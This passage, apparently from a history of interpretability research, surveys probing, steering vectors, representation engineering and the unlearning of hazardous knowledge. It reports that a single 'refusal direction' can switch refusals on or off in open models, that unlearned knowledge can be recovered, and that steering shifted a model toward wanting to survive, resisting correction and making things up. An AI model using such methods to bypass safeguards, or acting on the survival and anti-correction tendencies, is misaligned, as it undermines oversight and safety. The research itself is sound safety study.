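Kenneth Li, who had led the first study of Othello-GPT, next worked on truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Join each question to its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labeled pairs, and run LLaMA-7B on them.
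2. Save what each attention head computes at the last token, and train a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out pairs and keep the best 48.
4. For each of these heads, take the difference in means, pointing from false answers to true ones, and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
5. While the model writes, shift each chosen head's output along its direction by ασ, at every new token.

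The best head's probe was right 83.3 percent of the time, while many other probes did no better than guessing. The researchers set α to 15, which shifts a head's output by 15 standard deviations along the chosen direction. If σ, the standard deviation, is 0.2, the shift is 3. This is far beyond anything the head normally produces along that direction, although the head's output is only one of many terms in the residual stream.

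TruthfulQA also checks whether an answer is informative, since a model could avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment". Its main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Model | True (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1 | 36.1 |
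| LLaMA-7B with the intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with both | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca with the intervention | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna with the intervention | 88.6 | 74.0 |

The methods applied to LLaMA-7B in the upper rows used 5 percent of the questions, while those in the lower rows used half, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The intervention doubled Alpaca's score, but on LLaMA-7B it worked less well than putting a few good answers in the prompt.

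The loss of helpfulness is clearest for Vicuna. Dividing its second score by its first implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. As Li and colleagues increased α, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell. The intervention barely changed LLaMA-7B's accuracy at ranking ready-made answers, which went from 25.7 to 25.9 percent. On two other sets of factual questions, accuracy rose by 4.7 and 1.5 points with no further tuning, so the directions were useful beyond misconceptions.

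This is the clearest case of using probes to control a model. The probes were useful for choosing which heads to shift, but their weights did not give the best direction. In a separate comparison, LLaMA-7B had a combined score of 30.5 percent without an intervention. Shifting the heads along the probes' weights raised the score to 34.8 percent, and shifting them along the difference in means raised it to 42.3 percent. A direction from contrast-consistent search reached 33.4 percent, and a random direction reached 31.2 percent. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark found the same advantage for the difference in means in a LLaMA-2 model nearly twice as large.

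### A vector from two prompts

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, a method that uses no labels or probes. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same length, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first at one layer. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at that layer, starting from the first token. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

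They name word2vec's analogies as a predecessor, along with work on image generators in which researchers made faces smile by adding a direction. Li and colleagues, by contrast, cite Tenney and Belinkov alongside Alain and Bengio for their probes.

Turner and colleagues made a vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". Adding it at the best layer raised the share of texts containing a wedding-related word from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. The vector also worked at the first layer, where activations are little more than word vectors. Adding it there may be much like inserting the word "weddings" into the prompt, which requires no abstract representation of the topic.

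A later version of the paper includes tests on newer models. In one, the researchers asked OPT, a model from Meta, to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised its success on negative reviews from 44.5 to 56.4 percent and on positive ones from 17.5 to 43.2 percent. Steering also raised a measure of how unnatural the text was, from about 9 to 21 for negative reviews and to 24 for positive ones. The wedding vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. But the researchers picked the examples they display as the most striking of three attempts, and they list some vectors that failed.

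### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave this kind of work a name and a general method in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Inspired by neuroscience, they wanted to study patterns across a whole population of neurons instead of tracing connections between individual ones. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still divides the field as they did, into reading representations and controlling them.

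To read a concept, they put each text in a template that asks how much of the concept it contains, and save the model's activation at the last token. They pair the activations, subtract one from the other, and take the top principal component of the differences as the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 unlabelled texts are usually enough. For a behaviour such as honesty, they instead run the model on the same statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest, and compare the activations at each token of the response.

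The paper tests three methods of controlling the model. The first adds the reading vector, which is the same for every input. The second runs each question with two prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and the other for an untruthful one, and adds the difference between the resulting activations. This "contrast vector" is specific to each question but takes more than three times the computation. The third trains a few small matrices inside the model until its activations match the steered ones, so the trained model needs no extra computation. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions for two sizes of LLaMA-2 Chat.

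| Control | 7 billion parameters (%) | 13 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| A variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained matrices | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Asking the model for truthful answers had not raised the scores, even though the contrast vector is computed from a request for truthful answers and a request for untruthful ones. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other may remove what the prompts share and leave a cleaner signal, which the researchers can then amplify.

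Zou and colleagues conclude that the models had been dishonest, in that they knew better answers than they gave. "Dishonest" is a strong word here, because the standard version of the test picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and a popular misconception is probable text whether or not the model represents it as true. When the researchers asked the models to rate how truthful each answer was, average accuracy over three model sizes rose from 32.3 to 47.2 percent without access to the activations. Reading the activations raised it to about 60 percent, so some knowledge had remained hidden, but part of the original gap came from how the models were asked.

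They also trained matrices to reduce immoral behaviour and power-seeking in text adventure games. Across 30 games, the 13-billion-parameter model's score for power fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and its score for immorality from 96.6 to 92.4, without any loss of reward. Training them to increase both behaviours instead barely changed either score in that model.

### Averaging over many questions

Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's captures the intended difference between the prompts along with any others. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model is told that its developers would like to make it use more slang, and is asked whether it consents. The researchers appended "A" to one copy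 of each question and "B" to another, so the copies differed by one token. They subtracted one copy's activations at that token from the other's, averaged the differences over all the questions, and added the result to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt.

The figures below show the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat assigned to the answer showing each behaviour on 50 new questions. "Prompt" means an instruction to show the behaviour.

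| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
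| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and adding it to the prompt helped on five. It failed for flattery, where both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the score. A vector that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always affect free text. When GPT-4 rated the smaller model's written answers, the score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38, but the score for refusing stayed at 4.62.

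Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did no significant harm to general ability, which seems fair for most of the vectors. They measured ability by the probability the model gave to the right answer out of two, which was 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its margin over chance. Larger multiples of the vectors also made the model's text worse.

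*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives one reason why steering produces uneven results. A steering vector adds the same amount even when the model already shows the behaviour, so the vector's strength alone does not determine how the model will behave.

### How models represent refusal

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. When they added this vector to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one of Google's Gemma models replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it could not provide the information.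 The safety training of open models is fragile because their ordinary refusals also depended largely on this single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Such a simple result is surprising given how varied the training is, and later work has qualified it. A direction found by contrasting harmful with harmless requests could represent the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or both. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated the two. They found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when it did not refuse. Also in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal.

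*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, lack of ability and vague requests. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. Yet steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose that whether the model refuses depends only on the first coordinate of the vector its later layers receive. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises that coordinate by 1, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses. The second coordinate might affect only how the model phrases its refusal. The paper's analysis suggests a similar structure, in which all the kinds share a core and further features shape the style.

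### Persona vectors

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the difference in means to a model's character. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure uses this description to elicit responses with and without the trait. The difference in means gives the trait's persona vector, which developers can subtract to suppress the trait.

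The more novel use of persona vectors is to measure unintended changes in a model's character when it is fine-tuned for another purpose. Suppose a model's activations average 1 along the vector for flattery before fine-tuning and 3 after it. Developers who see this increase can check the model's answers for flattery and try to counteract it by steering. The vector then serves as both a probe and a control, but the earlier results on truth suggest that developers should check each use separately.

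Other researchers have since built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and added them together to combine traits. This works best when the traits don't interfere with each other, but they may if their directions overlap.

### Steering against simpler methods

By 2025, researchers had many ways to find a steering vector. One of the most prominent used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large collection. They need no labels, and researchers hoped that each direction would match a concept people could name and adjust. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared such methods with prompting, fine-tuning and other alternatives on tasks such as including a given concept in the answer to an unrelated instruction. Even simple baselines outperformed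 sparse autoencoders in these tests.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of that conclusion. When they used labels to choose and name the autoencoder's directions, steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. However, the method loses some of its original appeal because finding the right direction again requires supervision.

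A developer with a single goal could use a well-written prompt instead of steering, and comparisons of the two have given mixed results. Putting example answers in the prompt beat inference-time intervention on LLaMA-7B, while an instruction to be truthful did not help LLaMA-2 Chat. Panickssery and colleagues concede that more effort on their prompts might have narrowed the gap. Steering's advantage is that a developer can adjust its strength continuously, but it requires access to the activations, which companies generally do not give to outside users of their models.

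### What successful steering proves

Turner and colleagues argue that steering is stronger evidence than probing because it shows that a model uses information about a feature, at least in the limited contexts they examined. But a large added vector, like an erasure, can give later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, so a steered model may not work as it would with an ordinary prompt.

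Zou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of different kinds of evidence. They used several methods to search LLaMA-2 Chat for a direction representing how pleasant or desirable a situation is. For each direction, they measured how accurately it ranked pairs of situations, how much adding or subtracting it changed the tone of the model's text, and how far ranking accuracy fell after they removed it. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but adding it changed the text little or not at all. A direction taken from a pair of contrasting prompts ranked situations and steered the text well, but removing it made no noticeable difference to ranking accuracy. The difference in means had the best overall results across the three tests.

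Steering with the direction from the contrasting prompts was enough to change the model's behaviour, but the model evidently did not need that direction. If a developer removed such a direction to get rid of an unwanted trait, the trait might remain.

Steering also does not show what a direction represents. The vectors that raised scores on TruthfulQA might make a model more honest, more cautious, or more suspicious of popular beliefs. The increase in "no comment" answers fits caution at least as well as honesty, and the better results on other factual questions count somewhat against suspicion alone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need questions that an honest model and a cautious one should answer differently, such as easy ones with uncontroversial answers that a cautious model might still decline to give.

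## 2020–2024: linguistics and alignment researchers meet

By 2023, two groups of researchers with little contact were probing and steering the same kinds of language model. One had grown out of computational linguistics, while the other had begun with image models and then attracted people worried about the risks of advanced AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their history to explain how these groups formed and why the word "mechanistic" came to divide them. They tell it mainly from the computational-linguistics side because both had published on language models at that field's venues.

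### Two communities

The linguists met at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Their BlackboxNLP workshop was among the most popular at ACL conferences from its first year, 2018, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers in this track at ACL and a related conference, EMNLP, in 2020, and 160 in 2023. The track grew faster than any other the paper compared.

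Machine-learning researchers outside computational linguistics paid little attention to the field. At one of their main conferences in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that most of these researchers equated machine learning with classifying images, and interpretability with making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps. He and other researchers at OpenAI were looking for circuits in image models. Circuits are small groups of connected neurons that do a recognizable job, such as detecting curves.

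This approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 members of the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, whose neurons, layers and attention heads linguists had been studying for about five years. Linguists had described single attention heads that behave predictably, and the Anthropic researchers discovered how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given "ABABA" predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe still consider the Anthropic researchers' goals and methods a direct continuation of the linguists' work.

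Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a comic song about disputes in the field, Potts (2026) traces this interest partly to a 2019 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. In the post, Evan Hubinger set out Olah's case that interpretability would let people audit models for misaligned goals and design models more deliberately.

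Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many linguists did not know the community existed, and the newcomers may have thought the linguists weren't interested. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability started with papers from 2021 or 2022, after most of the debate about probes had taken place.

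In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. But Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the concern about catastrophe to the newcomers. They give social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools as the motives both groups share.

### The dispute over reinvention

Casper (2023), himself a safety researcher, argued in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that the safety community was isolating itself by renaming and repeating existing work. He had often heard safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. His main example was research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which Olah and colleagues called "polysemantic" and linked to "superposition". Other researchers had studied the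 same problem as "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". Casper also criticized Burns and colleagues for introducing contrast-consistent search without engaging with the probing literature, since others had already trained probes without labels.

Some readers of Casper's post disagreed. One thought that reinventing and reframing ideas was valuable in itself. Another objected to Casper's claim that explaining a circuit is much like program synthesis, an older field in which computers write programs. This reader thought the comparison was possible but far from obvious, and that calling it reinvention was much too strong. The objection seems right for that example, because two groups can work on similar problems without repeating each other's work. "Superposition" is a stronger example of reinvention, since the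 earlier paper used the same word for a closely related idea.

Later that year, Belinkov criticized the representation engineering paper by Zou and colleagues in a post, calling it important work that "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected work included direct precedents and improved baselines. Other language researchers made similar remarks about other papers. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

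A later version of the paper cites Alain and Bengio, Belinkov's review and the study that introduced amnesic probing, but Belinkov's complaint still partly applies because the paper's account of the history is questionable. Zou and colleagues write that the population-level view they took from neuroscience "currently has no analogue in machine learning", although linguists had been training classifiers on whole vectors, which are patterns across many units, since 2015. Zou and colleagues also describe earlier work on locating concepts in networks as mainly about vision models.

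Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, also noticed the overlap. In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, he points out that training a linear classifier on activations is an extremely well-known technique. In the one comparison he found in the Representation Engineering paper, a linear classifier read concepts as well as the new method did. He adds that a single experiment is not much evidence about which method is better in general.

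According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. This is a reasonable defense of the work on circuits, but not of representation engineering, which deliberately leaves out the connections between individual neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead defend the newcomers for bringing energy, opportunities and popularity to the field. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability research. Many linguists began to describe their own work as mechanistic.

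By 2022 the label "mechanistic" no longer identified a particular method. That year Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, wrote a popular guide that classified activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had developed alongside their form of patching. Nanda credited patching to Meng and colleagues, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first uses in neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and the other by Geiger and colleagues. Potts, a co-author of the second paper, says that Geiger had rediscovered the technique independently. Geiger and colleagues learned of the other paper before they published and cited it extensively. So researchers who knew the academic literature well also reinvented methods.

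In 2023 BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability, and Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit papers to the linguists' conferences. Nanda conceded at the panel that they had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but not at specialized language research venues. ACL's restrictions on posting papers online before review, since lifted, had put some of them off.

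### Tracing the tools to their sources

In 2017, long before sparse autoencoders became popular in safety research, Subramanian and colleagues used them to find interpretable features in word vectors. Potts notes that their design extended one in Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes. Barez and colleagues cite the same notes, along with older research on sparse coding, among the sources of the recent autoencoders. Safety researchers could therefore have arrived at the method without knowing the work on word vectors, so the similarity doesn't prove that they borrowed from it.

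Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of those published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside that subfield. In a survey of 138 people in language processing, 60 percent of those who did not work on interpretability said that it had given them research ideas. But Mosbach and colleagues found that highly influential papers in other subfields cited interpretability findings without being driven by them. They did not study the effect on fields outside language processing, so their figures don't measure how much safety researchers took from linguists.

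The authors of the early safety papers, and the sources they acknowledge for their methods, are more direct evidence.

| Tool | Early work connected with safety | Link to language research | Link to other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Dan Klein is a co-author; they cite the gender direction in word vectors | Proposals from alignment research |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Belinkov is a co-author; they adapt the method of Vig and colleagues | Bau's work on image generators, for the edit that follows |
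| Concept erasure | LEACE, 2023 | Shauli Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell are co-authors | Research on fairness |
| Steering vector | Turner and colleagues, 2023 | They cite word2vec's analogies | Directions in image generators |

Causal tracing has the clearest links to earlier research. Belinkov co-authored both the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues and the paper by Meng and colleagues, which also cites many of the linguists' early probing studies. Meng and colleagues based their editing method on Bau's work on images and on the idea of a matrix as an associative memory, which goes back to two papers from 1972. Open Philanthropy's alignment grant supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov, so safety funding paid for work whose methods came largely from research on language and images. Belinkov had therefore taken part in alignment-funded research before he criticized Zou and colleagues.

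Work on erasure links the two fields almost as directly. LEACE's lead author, Nora Belrose, worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies open language models. Her co-authors included Ravfogel, who had introduced nullspace projection, and Cotterell, who had helped argue for using the strongest probe. Researchers erased information to make systems fairer well before anyone did so out of concern about catastrophic risk.

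Steering vectors seem to have come from research on both language and vision. Turner and colleagues worked on alignment and developed their method in a series of blog posts before writing their paper. Subramani and colleagues had already published steering vectors for GPT-2 in 2022. One of them, Matthew Peters, had led the development of ELMo, a model that linguists often probed.

Linguists had studied probes more closely than any other tool, yet their influence on the first truth probes is the hardest to document. Klein may have introduced Burns and colleagues to probing, but their citations don't show it. Anyone who learned the technique from Alain and Bengio would have got it from computer vision. The following year, "Inference-Time Intervention" cited work from both fields, so later probes had mixed origins.

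### Which warnings safety researchers took up

The linguists' best-known warning was that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Meng and colleagues took it directly from Belinkov's review, describing probing as "dissociated from the network's behavior" and causal methods as a way to avoid misleading correlations. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark and by Zou and colleagues addressed the same concern, but that doesn't prove the linguists had persuaded anyone, since researchers who want to control a model have to intervene on it anyway.

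Alignment researchers adopted control tasks less readily, and Burns and colleagues did not discuss them. The first study of Othello-GPT did use the older comparison with untrained networks.

Language researchers applied similar checks to newer methods. Potts describes distributed alignment search, which he and Geiger helped develop. Suppose researchers think a model solving 2 × (3 + 5) stores the bracketed sum along some direction in its activations. They also run the model on 3 × (2 + 1) and copy the second activation's component along a candidate direction into the first run. If the direction holds the sum, the answer should change from 16 to 6, because the model is now multiplying 2 by 3. They adjust the direction until such swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible.

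With that much freedom, the search can find apparent structure even in a random network, much as probes had found parts of speech in untrained ones. Potts and his colleagues have therefore compared their results with random baselines since their first work on the method in 2023, and in 2024 they added a measure of selectivity. Potts says that structure found in random networks doesn't carry over to new cases in any meaningful way, so he considers new cases the best test. But he cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently powerful non-linear method can find arbitrary structure in a network, and he doubts that hard test cases alone would solve this problem.

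Language researchers also pressed for comparisons with simpler methods. Potts, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning helped write *AxBench*, and Manning had earlier developed the structural probe with Hewitt. Potts says that most negative evaluations of sparse autoencoders carried little weight until influential insiders became critical too. He helped write one of those evaluations, so he is hardly neutral, and others have disputed part of its conclusion. But his account fits an earlier one by Casper, a member of the safety community, who described researchers as engaging too little with outside work.

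By 2026 the two groups were less separate. Yanai Elazar, who introduced amnesic probing, co-wrote the safety survey by Barez and colleagues, as did Saphra and Bengio. The survey traces probing to the linguists' papers as well as to Alain and Bengio, and recommends control tasks to safety researchers.

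## 2024–2026: confining and removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model so that the model itself can't answer questions about it, whereas concept erasure is meant to keep classifiers from detecting a concept in the model's representations. Unlearning first attracted attention because of privacy law, and most early methods removed particular records or facts. Making a model useless for building a biological weapon requires removing a whole body of knowledge, and no rewording of a question should bring it back. This is harder to check than an edit to a single fact, which a researcher can test with a few prompts.

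### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 of the questions concern biology, 1,990 computer security and 408 chemistry.

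A list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They withheld 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones. A high score still doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that also requires combining many pieces of knowledge in the right order.

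### Scrambling the activations

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), grew out of representation engineering, and several people worked on both. It fine-tunes a model to minimize

‖h′ − cu‖² + α‖g′ − g‖²

averaged over many tokens. Here h′ is the changed model's activation on hazardous text at one chosen layer, u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout, and c is a number that sets how far to push. The second term compares the changed model's activation on ordinary text, g′, with the original model's, g, and α sets how much this counts.

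If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 20, the target is (12, 16). For a hazardous passage with activation (3, 1), the first term of the loss is 9² + 15² = 306, and training moves the activation towards the target. An ordinary passage's activation of (1, 2) should stay where it is, and moving it to (1, 3) would add α to the loss. Unlike a steering vector, RMU shifts only some activations, so the later layers receive unusually large, meaningless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for everything else.

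Li and colleagues changed the weights of just three layers. They took hazardous text from biology papers and the code-sharing site GitHub, not from the test questions, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. They did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. The table reports scores on WMDP, where guessing would score 25 percent, and on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge mentioned earlier.

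| Model | WMDP biology, before / after (%) | WMDP security, before / after (%) | MMLU, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 63.7 / 31.2 | 44.0 / 28.2 | 58.1 / 57.1 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 75.3 / 30.7 | 49.7 / 29.0 | 72.6 / 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 / 34.0 | 52.0 / 30.8 | 68.2 / 67.1 |

The best of three older methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8 percent and cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU lowered the conversation score only to 7.10.

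Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still inside the models by training linear probes to pick the right answer from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. But a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes so few layers, might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They argued that a company serving a model over the internet could apply RMU after all other training.

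However, anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by training the model further, rewording questions or getting around its safeguards in other ways. In some cases, the further training was unrelated to the removed subject.

### Does location help with removal?

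RMU does not locate where a model stores hazardous knowledge. If unlearning fails because the knowledge is still in the model, locating it first might help. Ravfogel and Geva, who had earlier worked on erasure and factual recall, tried this with Hong and others in 2024. They targeted the MLP layers that held traces of the knowledge but found no practical method that removed the traces.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had more success by choosing the layers differently. They started from the account of recall in which early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and later components extract the right one. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so they suspected it favors the extraction stage. Editing that stage could block one route to the answer but leave the fact available by another.

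To find the earlier stage, they trained probes to predict the sport of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players from the activations at each layer. The model presumably retrieved the sport in the layers where accuracy rose fastest, so they edited only the MLP layers there. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those from editing the same number of weights chosen by tracing.

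They then tested whether the edits had removed the old answers. When they replaced the original prompt with multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often than the others. They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the lost accuracy in models edited at the layers identified by tracing, but only about 20 percent in models edited at the lookup layers.

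Hase and colleagues had found that tracing is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Guo and colleagues likewise found that edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. But Hase and colleagues measured only whether an edit changed the answer, whereas Guo and colleagues also measured whether the change survived a new format and retraining. An edit that overrides a fact while other layers still supply it can change the answer but fail to survive those further tests. Where an edit is made may therefore matter more for removing knowledge than for changing an answer.

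The evidence for this is still narrow. Guo and colleagues also found that the old sports were harder to read with probes from models edited at the lookup layers, but they had used probes to choose those layers, so this test is less independent than the other two. The retraining test distinguished the methods on only one task. When the researchers edited the facts about every player of one sport, retraining on half of the players revealed the answer for the rest, since they all shared it. When they edited varied facts from CounterFact, no method let the old answers return. The CounterFact facts also don't fall into a few categories, so the researchers couldn't use probes to choose layers and had to trace the paths between components instead, and knowledge of virology is even harder to categorize.

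### Deciding where knowledge will go

The simplest way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. But sorting billions of documents requires classifiers that use little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues describe a 2025 classifier that caught 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it removed over 8 percent of the training data.

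In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed a different approach called gradient routing. One of them, Alexander Turner, had helped develop activation addition. In gradient routing, developers choose a small part of the network before training and make dangerous knowledge collect there, instead of searching for it in a finished model. Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It controls which weights each text can change.

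1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons.
2. On text labeled as unwanted, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, but set those outside the reserved part to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
3. On text labeled as harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
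4. On text without a confident label, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose a model has only two weights, r in the general part and f in the reserved part. Both start at 0, and the model predicts a biology passage correctly when r + f = 1. Ordinary training raises both to 0.5, so deleting f would leave half of what the model learned. If we set the gradient for r to zero, training raises only f, to 1, and deleting f removes everything the model learned.

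This example also suggests why the method tolerates missing labels. Once f has reached 1, the prediction for an unlabeled biology passage is already correct, so r stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues had predicted that the reserved part would absorb unlabeled text in roughly this way. But if someone has wrongly labeled the passage as harmless, step 3 switches f off and r has to learn the biology. It is therefore safer to leave a doubtful passage unlabeled than to label it harmless.

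Gradient routing originally blocked gradients at the activations, which also disrupted the training signal for earlier layers and let some unwanted knowledge into the general weights. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones only when updating the weights.

### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide any share of the labels and test how much Spanish the model still knew by measuring how badly it predicted Spanish text.

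With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so in effect less than 1 percent had leaked into the general weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent even when 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled. With data filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because everything the filter misses goes into ordinary training. But the SGTM model was worse at predicting English than the filtered model. When 1 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled, it did about as well as the filtered model had after 80 percent of its training.

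In the second, more realistic experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

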